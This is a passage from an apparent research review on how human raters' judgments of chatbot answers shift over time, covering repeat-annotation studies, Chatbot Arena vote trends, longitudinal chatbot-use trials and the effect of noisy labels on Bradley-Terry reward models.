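In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people judge the same texts twice. The texts were AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and the raters identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Ten raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

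On average, raters kept 65% of their technique labels. They had chosen about 2.4 of the 20 techniques per dialogue, so random selection would have kept only about 12%. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.44 between a rater's two sets of labels. It was higher for the experts (0.51) than for the others (0.39). Raters were most consistent about techniques with clear outward signs. They kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", making a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, but only 41% for "liking".

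Some changes went mainly in one direction, as you would expect if raters were learning. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but raters used "labeling" 46% more often the second time and "liking" 25% less. The most common switch was from "liking" to "labeling". If raters had been guessing between the two, about as many switches should have gone the other way. Raters also worked faster, averaging 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and felt more certain of their answers.

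The evidence that the later labels were better is weaker. Agreement between different raters rose only from 0.32 to 0.33, which could easily be chance. The experts described more intentions and consequences the second time, but their descriptions weren't necessarily more accurate, and greater confidence isn't proof of greater skill. Raters also reported a heavier workload and rated their own performance lower after the second round.

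Markiewicz and colleagues also tested the labels as training data. They gave a language model 30 example dialogues with either the early or the late labels, then compared its answers with the raters' labels for the main set. The model scored 0.536 with the late labels and 0.521 with the early ones, where 1 means identical sets of techniques. This small gain shows that the late labels matched the main set better, but there was no independent answer key to check whether the early or late labels were correct.

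A calibration session after the first round could explain part of the improvement. The organisers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings, but avoided discussing example texts. Raters gave both the main labels and the late labels after this session, so the two sets might match better because raters had the same clarifications both times. The study can't separate the session's effect from that of practice.

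A third round would help distinguish learning from continuing noise. If raters had learned to use the labels more consistently, their second and third sets should agree more closely than their first and second. If they were still uncertain about the same techniques, the level of agreement should be about the same for both pairs.

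## How raters' opinions and standards shift over months and years

Most repeat tests end within a few weeks, but a reward model can stay in use for much longer. In that time, raters may get used to AI systems, expect more of them, or be replaced by new raters with different tastes.

### The PRISM participants two years later

In late 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset and wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited them back in September 2025 for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 people from 52 countries took part.

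The share of these people who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Their stated preferences seemed to change much less. The researchers showed each person their 2023 statement, and 488 of the 530 (92.0%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. When participants were then allowed to edit the statement, 248 (46.8%) did so, changing 121 characters on average, or roughly 20 words. The researchers also sorted the qualities people asked for into 20 themes. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

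Many people changed their statement even though they agreed with it. Even if all 42 people who did not agree made edits, at least 206 of the 488 who agreed must have made edits too. Some edits only tidied the wording, but others removed a rule or added exceptions.

Agreeing with an old statement is a weaker test than judging the old answers again. Most people would accept "be honest, clear and polite" in any year, but it doesn't determine which of two honest, clear and polite answers is better. A rater could start to care more about brevity than politeness and still agree with the statement. Participants also knew that they had written the statement, which encourages agreement, and people will often defend a choice they never made if they think they made it. A stricter test would have participants write a new statement before seeing the old one, or judge the 2023 answers again without seeing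 their earlier scores.

In PRISM-X, participants wrote new prompts and judged answers from new models. The paper reports a "self-consistency" figure of 68.8%, but this compares two judgments from the same sitting. It is the share of trials in which a participant's highest-rated chatbot was also the one they ranked first.

### Models trained on the 2023 ratings

PRISM-X contains one indirect test of whether the old ratings still apply. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train a small Llama model on everyone's 2023 ratings. They trained a second version that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. In 2025, participants did a blind comparison of these two models, the original Llama model, and a version that received a written description of the user.

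| Model | Share of trials in which participants preferred its first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal adjustment | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

The 2023 ratings were therefore still informative about what people liked almost two years later. Much of that information was about shared tastes, and some was about length. Participants tended to choose longer answers, and the first answers from the two trained models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the original model. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage of the model without personal adjustments shrank considerably.

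The test provides weaker evidence about whether individual tastes lasted, because the personal adjustment raised ratings by only about 1.5 points out of 100. People's distinctive tastes may have faded since 2023, or the training may have captured little of them. Testing the same models in 2023 would have helped separate these explanations and shown how much of the overall advantage had disappeared by 2025.

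### Votes on chatbots that did not change

The PRISM statements describe what people want from an answer, but not how good it must be before they accept it. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, give some evidence of both. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". A vote for "both are bad" depends on the visitor's standard for an acceptable answer.

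Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases (e.g. gpt-4-0613) and models with published weights. They left out names like gemini-pro, which can refer to a newer model from one month to the next.

Better models kept replacing worse ones, so a simple monthly average would hide a change in raters' standards. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that time, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. If raters had kept the same standard, they should have rejected fewer answers.

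To remove the effect of new models, Chen and colleagues gave each pair of models its own baseline, known as a fixed effect:

$$\text{BothBad}_{i} = \alpha_{p} + \beta\, t_i + \varepsilon_{i}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The baseline $\alpha_p$ covers everything constant about the pair of models, including how good they are. The time $t_i$ is in months, so $\beta$ is the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes for the same two models.

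The share rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. At that rate, a share of 17.1%, the average in these data, would rise to about 18.8% after one month. The estimate from the 2024 votes alone, which make up 92% of the total, was 1.91 points a month.

Few pairs of models stayed on the site for the whole period, so the long-run trend combines data from many pairs over short, overlapping periods. But raters judged fourteen pairs at least 50 times in each of 2023 and 2024, and "both are bad" votes became more common for every one of them. Across the fourteen pairs combined, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of 5.3 months.

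Raters' choices between the two answers changed much less than their "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 points over the 7.4 months of data. When raters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval for that trend corresponds to a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the whole period.

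The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, then settled at about 4 to 6 points below its starting level. This evidence is weaker because few people voted in that period and the models were a small, early group. Still, stable comparisons are well established only for 2024.

### The same raters and the newcomers

Standards on the site could have risen because existing raters became stricter or because stricter people joined. To distinguish between these, Chen and colleagues first gave each rater a baseline, in addition to the one for each pair of models. Among 24,508 raters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month.

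They then compared votes that the same rater cast on the same two models more than a month apart. The rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes and has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.6.

Even in this test, the rater saw the same two models but usually with a new prompt and new answers, so the test did not repeat a comparison in the sense used for repeat agreement. Chen and colleagues also identified raters by internet address, so a family or office may count as one person, and someone with two devices as two.

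Newcomers were stricter as well. The researchers looked only at each rater's first recorded vote and found that "both are bad" became 1.25 points more common with each later month of arrival. By August 2024, a newcomer was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer judging the same two models in May 2023. Newcomers could not have learned their stricter standards from earlier recorded votes on the site. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere, or the site may have begun to attract more demanding people.

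Practice on the site seems to explain only part of the change within raters. When Chen and colleagues controlled for how many votes a rater had already cast, the monthly rise was 1.50 points instead of 1.90.

### Other reasons for harsher votes

The votes could also have become harsher because people wrote harder prompts, companies changed how they ran the models, or the website changed. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on votes where each of these changes should matter less. The last column of the table divides the monthly rise by the average share of "both are bad" votes.

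| Votes or method used | Monthly rise, percentage points | Average share of "both are bad" | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
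| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 | 17.1% | 6% |

The rise was smaller for easy prompts and for models with stable answer lengths, but raters also rejected these answers less often to begin with. Relative to the average, the rise was about the same in the first five rows. The smaller rises therefore may not mean that harder prompts or changed settings caused part of the main result.

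The row on answer length matters because a fixed model can still behave differently if a company changes the model's instructions or settings. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, grew 5.9% longer each month even though its weights were fixed. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their test for stable length.

Updates to the voting page may explain some of the increase, because the rise was slower when the researchers counted only changes between updates. However, the jumps at major updates were on average no larger than those at regularly spaced comparison dates at least ten days from any major update. Excluding the final week, when traffic and "both are bad" votes jumped, lowers the main estimate from 1.71 to 1.56.

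Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out as an explanation, because the voting records do not include the text. They do include the language, whether a prompt involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty labels that an AI model assigned. Adjusting for these and for conversation length lowers the rise only to 1.57 points a month.

These labels measure difficulty only crudely, so the researchers calculated how much unmeasured differences between prompts could matter. The measured features explained 2% of the variation in votes on the same two models. If unmeasured features had effects of the same kind, the two sets together would need to explain about 23% to remove the trend completely. If they explained 10%, a rise of about 1 point a month would remain. The full prompts might well explain much more than the labels do, so harder prompts could account for a substantial part of the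 change.

If the raters did change, they could have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming "pickier", and the votes can't distinguish between them. The researchers suggest that people judge an answer against the AI they are used to, so better models make older ones look worse. Raters were not harsher right after voting on a strong model, which suggests that any such adjustment builds up slowly. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost exactly in step with time, so the votes can't show that better models were the cause.

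### What a higher standard does to a score

To see what this means for a reward model, suppose that a rater accepts an answer with probability

$$P(\text{accept } y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - c\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score and $c$ is her standard. If poem A scores 1.39 above her standard, she accepts it 80% of the time. If her standard then rises by 0.5, its lead falls to 0.89 and she accepts it only 71% of the time. For comparison, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% in "both are bad" votes is also a shift of 0.5 on this scale.

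Her choices between two answers do not depend on $c$, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her old comparisons would still predict them. But a model fitted to her old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would overestimate how often she now accepts an answer. A developer who shows users only answers with at least a 75% predicted chance of acceptance would still show poem A, because the model predicts 80%, although the true chance is now 71%.

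Mixing ratings from different periods can also hide progress. On Arena, raters rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 as in May 2023, even though the later models were much stronger. A reward model trained on such acceptance ratings without dates could learn that the older and newer answers were about equally good, even though people comparing them directly would prefer the newer ones.

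A changed standard can still affect Bradley-Terry scores through how developers count "both are bad" votes. One common choice, which Chen and colleagues use to rate the models, is to count such a vote as half a win for each side. Suppose raters pick a winner in 71% of votes and choose the stronger model in two thirds of those. If all other votes count as half-wins, the stronger model gets 62% of the wins, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.48. If raters then pick a winner in only 56% of votes, as a fall of the size seen on Arena in 2024 would imply, its share drops to 59% and the gap to 0.38. The gap shrinks by about a fifth, even though raters who pick a winner still choose the stronger model two thirds of the time.

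Leaving out the "both are bad" votes avoids this, but it can change which prompts remain in the data. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of comparisons on easy prompts and 80% on an equal number of hard ones, which is 70% overall. If raters raise their standards and therefore reject both answers on half of the hard prompts, its share of the remaining comparisons falls to 67%. Arena's flat trend in 2024 suggests this effect was small there, but it might matter more in other data.

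Judgments of unchanged models can help correct the absolute scores. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This suggests that most of the change was common to all the models, although harder prompts could have caused it as well as stricter raters. Showing raters the same saved answers each month would give a cleaner correction because the prompts would also stay fixed.

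### New users and changed users

A large group can show a trend even if its individual members have not changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied this in chat logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot by comparing a daily sample of all conversations between April and September 2024 with the full histories of about 12,000 users.

Use of the chatbot changed over these six months. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. To see whether individuals had changed, the researchers compared the first and last quarters of each user's active days. Users' messages became 6 to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, but changes in the whole population were about three times as large as those within individuals.

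The rest came mainly from new users. Among people who used the chatbot on only one to four days, those who started later behaved differently from those who started earlier. Most had little time to develop new habits, so the difference came largely from a change in who was joining.

On Arena, by contrast, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same rater, slightly more than the overall rise of 1.71, so new arrivals cannot explain the increase alone. This is compatible with the Bing Copilot result, because a person can keep asking a chatbot for the same kind of help while becoming harder to satisfy. If people's habits were as stable on Arena as on Bing Copilot, it would also be less likely that existing raters voted more harshly because their prompts got harder. But people who visit a site to compare chatbots may test them in ways that ordinary users don't.

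Hicke and Tomlinson measured people's behavior rather than what they preferred or accepted. They also looked for changes that users shared, so they could have missed changes that cancel out, such as some people writing longer messages while others write shorter ones. Their results still matter for developers who train on feedback from a product's users. If the feedback changes over six months, a developer should check whether the same people have changed before concluding that old ratings misrepresent them.

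### Lasting changes in social attitudes

Survey researchers have studied for much longer whether adults change their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how a person answers the same question over several years. In the first, which they call active updating, each answer builds on the last:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is whatever has influenced the person since the last interview, and its effect carries over into later answers. In the second, settled dispositions, each answer varies around a fixed personal baseline $U$:

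$$y_t = U + v_t$$

A news story or a bad day can still influence one answer, but the next starts again from $U$.

Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart in a large group. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, explain the test, which predicts the third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_1$$

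If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, and $\phi$ should be close to 1. If their views are settled, the first two answers should predict the third equally well, and $\phi$ should be close to 0.5. For example, if someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, the updating model predicts another 4 and the settled model predicts a 3, ignoring any pull towards the group average.

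Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to the 183 General Social Survey questions. They found no sign of updating on about 40% and only weak signs on most of the rest. The exceptions included some questions about gay rights, on which American opinion was moving at the time. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour, such as attending church, than in private attitudes.

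Vaisey and Kiley got a similar result with a second method, fitting several versions of both models to the same questions separately for each of the survey's three panels. The settled model fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and the updating model in 16%, while neither fitted clearly better in the rest. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home or went to bars.

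People count as "settled" here if their answers vary around a fixed average, even if they have no opinion and answer at random. The results therefore agree with the finding that raters often reverse a choice without changing their minds for good. If political attitudes are a fair guide to preferences between chatbot answers, most reversals over two to four years would come from choice noise or passing influences.

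Longer surveys give more reason to expect change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that findings of stability from short panels conflict with growing evidence that people change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers mostly testing whether people change, and argues that they should also measure how much of the difference between people comes from change. Neither of the two tests above can show what share of people changed their views.

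These tests could also miss the kind of change that Arena's votes suggest, because they detect only answers that move relative to other people's. If every rater's standard rose by the same amount, the strictest rater in the first interview would still be the strictest in the third, and the settled model would fit well once it allowed for a change in the average. Vaisey and Kiley checked separately for such shared shifts, and a model with no change in the average fitted 83% of their cases acceptably. But most of their questions concerned subjects that adults had known for years, whereas chatbots improved quickly during the Arena study, and about a fifth of the returning PRISM participants had never used one in 2023.

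## How using an AI system changes people's judgments of it

The votes on Chatbot Arena don't show whether using better chatbots made people harder to please. Studies that follow people as they use an AI system provide better evidence. Use can change a person's judgment in two ways. She may act on an answer and learn something she couldn't see when she first read it, such as that the advice was wrong. Or repeated use may change what she enjoys and whom she turns to, even if she learns nothing new about any particular answer.

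### Rating an answer again after using it

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it ends, and again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework.

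| What participants rated, on five-point scales | Ratings that changed, out of 71 | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 (76%) | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 40 (56%) | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Clarity | 29 (41%) | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Accuracy | 23 (32%) | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Harmfulness | 15 (21%) | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

The second judgments were less favourable on all five scales, including harmfulness, where a higher rating is worse. Choice noise alone should raise about as many ratings as it lowers, so it doesn't explain why 32 trust ratings fell and only 8 rose.

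However, the changes may come from very few people. The paper gives a p-value of 0.068 for clarity, but the value would be below one in a hundred million if 29 independent ratings had all fallen. The usual approximation to the paper's test gives 0.068 for four changes in the same direction, and the paper's 0.083 for harmfulness fits three equal changes. The researchers may therefore have tested one figure per participant, in which case only four people lowered their clarity ratings and three raised their harmfulness ratings.

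Interviews suggested some reasons people changed their minds. A realtor repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Checking could also improve someone's opinion of an answer. A teaching assistant read several papers after discussing a project with a chatbot, then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

BITE sent the second questionnaire when a participant opened a Gmail message on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, without observing whether the participant had acted on the answer. A booking confirmation might trigger it, but so might an unrelated message about travel. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also did not use randomisation, so no group rated its conversations again without such a prompt. The second questionnaire showed participants the old conversation and asked whether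 they would now rate it differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more wary of the chatbot's praise.

These were ratings of single conversations, not comparisons. If a rater loses trust in every answer equally, her comparisons don't change, just as they don't when she applies a higher standard to every answer. They change only if some answers lose more trust than others. Suppose a rater has a 70% chance of preferring a confident travel plan to a more cautious one. She then tries to book and finds that the hotel prices in the confident plan are wrong, which lowers the chance to 40%. The gap between the two scores goes from 0.85 in favour of the confident plan to 0.41 against it. She may have wanted accurate prices all along, in which case her goals haven't changed and she has only learned which plan meets them.

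### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence that exposure changes what people like comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trials involved 3,534 adults in the UK and tested what the researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences of its own or shows a personal interest in the user.

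The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activations of a Llama model. Adding more of the vector made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made the chatbot cooler and more formal. This gave five versions, including the default, two warmer ones and two cooler ones.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people were in a second trial, in which they had a single conversation and answered a further survey about a month later. In both trials, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomise who entered which trial.

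After every conversation in the main trial, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The warmer versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the cooler ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cooler versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cooler versions more. Getting used to the rating scale probably doesn't explain the change, because both groups used it equally often and their ratings moved in opposite directions.

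The topic of conversation had a similar effect. People at first rated personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but the gap shrank by 0.22 points a session, a rate that would have closed it after about 12 sessions. Warmth made little difference to how helpful people found the chatbot, and that difference did not change significantly over the month. A developer who asked only which chatbot was more helpful might therefore never notice that the appeal of warmth was fading.

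As one measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may be due more to the end of the trial than to steadily growing attachment. Another sign of attachment, the feeling that the chatbot understood them, fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions.

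At the end of the month, people who had used a warmer version were also more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. In the single-conversation trial, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that repeated use strengthens the effect, but only a trial that randomised the number of conversations could establish that.

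Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a split between liking and wanting. They classified 23% of participants as liking the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder about the conversations ending. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a cooler one, one more would show both changes.

Each participant in the main trial used and rated only one version, so the 11-point lead is a difference between groups of people. A narrower lead suggests that experienced users would also choose a warm answer over a plain one less often, but no participant compared two answers, so the trial did not test this. The attachment results concern the broader question of whether people want to keep using AI for company.

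### Choosing between an AI and a person

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

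Afterwards, participants chose a partner for the next time they had such an experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in people who had wanted a human.

Most of the gap between the two groups afterwards seems to have opened because people warmed to talking with a stranger, rather than because AI drew people away from human company. According to the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had already chosen AI, as had 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. The share choosing AI rose by about 2 points after a chat with an AI and fell by about 17 points after a chat with a person. These changes are only approximate because the first question was about another participant and the second was about a "human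 stranger" next time.

Part of this may be learning rather than a change of taste, since participants seem to have found their chat partner, whether human or AI, better than they expected. Before the chat, they expected a human to be more judgmental than an AI, and an AI to be less supportive than a human. Afterward, those who had talked to a person rated humans 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale, and those who had talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive.

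People who had chosen beforehand to talk to an AI and got one also found the conversation more empathetic and enjoyable than people who had chosen a human and got an AI. Shi and colleagues had another AI model rate the empathy in the chatbot's messages, and its ratings did not differ between the two groups. Similar answers may therefore get different ratings depending on whether the rater wanted to talk to an AI. However, the choice was not random, so people who prefer AI may differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

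A longer study, which the team ran with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, and to either typing or speaking. The final sample had 981 people. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a person.

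| Assigned topic | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a person, first day | Chose a person, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| No set topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% could have other causes, such as news about AI or repeatedly answering surveys about it. The difference between topics is better evidence. AI became more popular among people assigned personal topics or no topic, but not among those assigned non-personal ones, so daily chatbot use alone was apparently not enough to change whom people wanted to confide in.

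However, AI was already 11 points more popular in the personal group than in the non-personal group on the first day. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final sample, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference between the topics after adjusting for the initial choice of AI, but this adjustment can't correct for everything that leads people to drop out.

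These experiments measured which kind of partner people said they would choose. They did not measure what people actually chose or how they judged chatbot answers. A person who now prefers to confide in an AI may still judge any two answers exactly as before.

### Five days of relationship advice

Personalisation could also change people's judgments as they use a system. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a survey the person had completed, or one with no personal information.

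Participants answered the same questions after every session. Their sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by an average of 0.15 scale points a session, or about 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth. They also came to find it more competent and more useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, so they were not giving higher ratings to everything.

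Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. One exception was readiness to take advice, which was lower in both personalised groups after the first session. The survey group then partly caught up. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember in that first session, so the gap can't have come from recalled personal details. But its instructions differed from the ordinary chatbot's, which may have been enough to change how it gave advice.

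The study randomised the type of chatbot people used but had no group that went without AI. The increase in closeness could therefore have come from talking about relationships for five days in a row, from answering the same questions daily, or from the chatbot itself. A new topic each day may also have made later conversations feel more useful.

Using the chatbot also seems to have affected how comfortable some participants were with asking people for advice. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but stayed about the same in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

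Closeness rose over these five days, whereas in the four-week trial people felt less and less understood. The studies used different questions, topics and models, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they show that a developer can't assume familiarity always improves or always worsens people's opinion of a chatbot. As in the other studies, participants rated one system and never chose between two of its answers.

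### From a snapshot to changed judgments

Developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, which is when Kirk and colleagues found the warmer versions most appealing. They argue that training on these preferences overestimates how much people will like warmth in the long run. Using the trained system then changes people's judgments, which can make the preferences it was trained on out of date.

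Suppose that 62% of raters prefer a warm answer to a plain one when they see the two for the first time. In a Bradley-Terry model this is a score gap of 0.49. The next stage of training turns this modest preference into a much stronger habit. If the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often, the training objective is highest when the share of warm answers is

$$\pi(\text{warm}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,\text{warm}) - r(x,\text{plain})}{\tau}\right)$$

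where $\tau$ again sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\tau = 0.2$, the trained chatbot gives the warm answer 92% of the time. Now suppose that after a month of these answers, only 54% of users would still choose the warm one. The gap would be 0.16, and the same training would give a chatbot that is warm 69% of the time. The reward model still predicts its original raters correctly, but those raters had not yet used the system. To predict experienced users as well, the reward would have to depend on what the system has already done.

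Collecting new data doesn't necessarily solve this. If the developer hires new raters and again shows them each answer once, 62% may again choose the warm answer, because they too are giving first impressions. To learn what experienced users prefer, the developer has to ask people who have used the system for some time.

With comparisons from experienced users, the loop could correct itself. These users choose the warm answer less often, so the next reward model favors it less and the next chatbot is less warm. If the developer instead rewards whatever keeps people coming back, training could keep reinforcing warmth. The 23% who liked the chatbot less while growing sadder about its absence might rate warm answers lower but return just as often. The developer would then draw opposite conclusions about warmth from the same people's ratings and visits.

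The month-long study with OpenAI hints at which answers such a developer might end up rewarding. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI for personal issues at the end, with odds about twice as high for each standard deviation increase in validation. The researchers didn't assign these replies at random, so people already drawn to AI may have shared more feelings for the chatbot to validate.

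People sometimes discover an answer's mistakes only after acting on it. If a developer collects ratings before then, training can favour answers that sound reliable over answers that are correct. Users who relied on a wrong answer may then distrust confident answers in general, including correct ones, and rate them lower in the next round.

Each of the four studies covers only part of this loop. None of the researchers trained a new model on the changed judgments to see how people responded to it. Kirk and colleagues did find that relationship-seeking behaviour was becoming more common. They had an AI model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Training on first impressions could have caused this, but so could companies deliberately giving their chatbots friendlier personalities.

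A simpler experiment would test whether use changes people's comparisons at all. Researchers could randomly assign people to use either a warm chatbot or a plain one for a month, and have both groups choose between the same saved pairs of answers before and after. If the groups' choices matched before the month but differed afterwards, the difference would measure how much use had changed the judgments that a reward model learns from.

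## What unstable judgments do to the fitted reward

A rater's instability affects a reward model only through the choices that developers store. Its effect on the fitted scores depends on whether reversed choices favour both answers equally or lean towards one, and on whether raters' preferences changed during data collection.

### Flips in both directions

The Bradley-Terry model already allows choices to become less predictable when two answers are close. But a rater who misclicks or stops reading may reverse her choice even when one answer is far better. Suppose such errors reverse every label with the same probability $e$, whichever answer it favours. If raters would otherwise pick A with probability $p$, the share of stored choices that go to A is

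$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.90$ and $e = 0.10$, A wins 82% of the stored choices, and the fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A rater who picks at random on one comparison in five has the same effect, because half of her random picks go to each answer.

Suppose most raters prefer response A to response B, and each judgment flips with probability $e$. A's lead over an even split is then multiplied by $1-2e$, so A stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 50%. In the fitted reward, large gaps between responses shrink proportionally more than small ones.

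| Choice rate for A without flips | Gap without flips | Gap with 10% flipped | Gap with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

When raters flip 10% of labels, no answer can win more than 90% of the choices, so no gap in fitted reward can exceed 2.20. The reward model then underestimates how much better the clear winners are.

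Errors do less harm when they occur mostly on close calls. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who pick the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is that answer's true reward advantage and a lower $\beta$ means a less careful rater. These errors multiply every gap in the fitted reward by $\beta$, so a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large.

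Smaller gaps also weaken the next stage of training, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same. If that model writes answers like A and B equally often and $\tau$ is 0.5, a gap of 2.20 produces a chatbot that writes answers like A 99% of the time. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers that to 95%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 79%. A developer could lower $\tau$ to compensate, but no single value would restore every gap.

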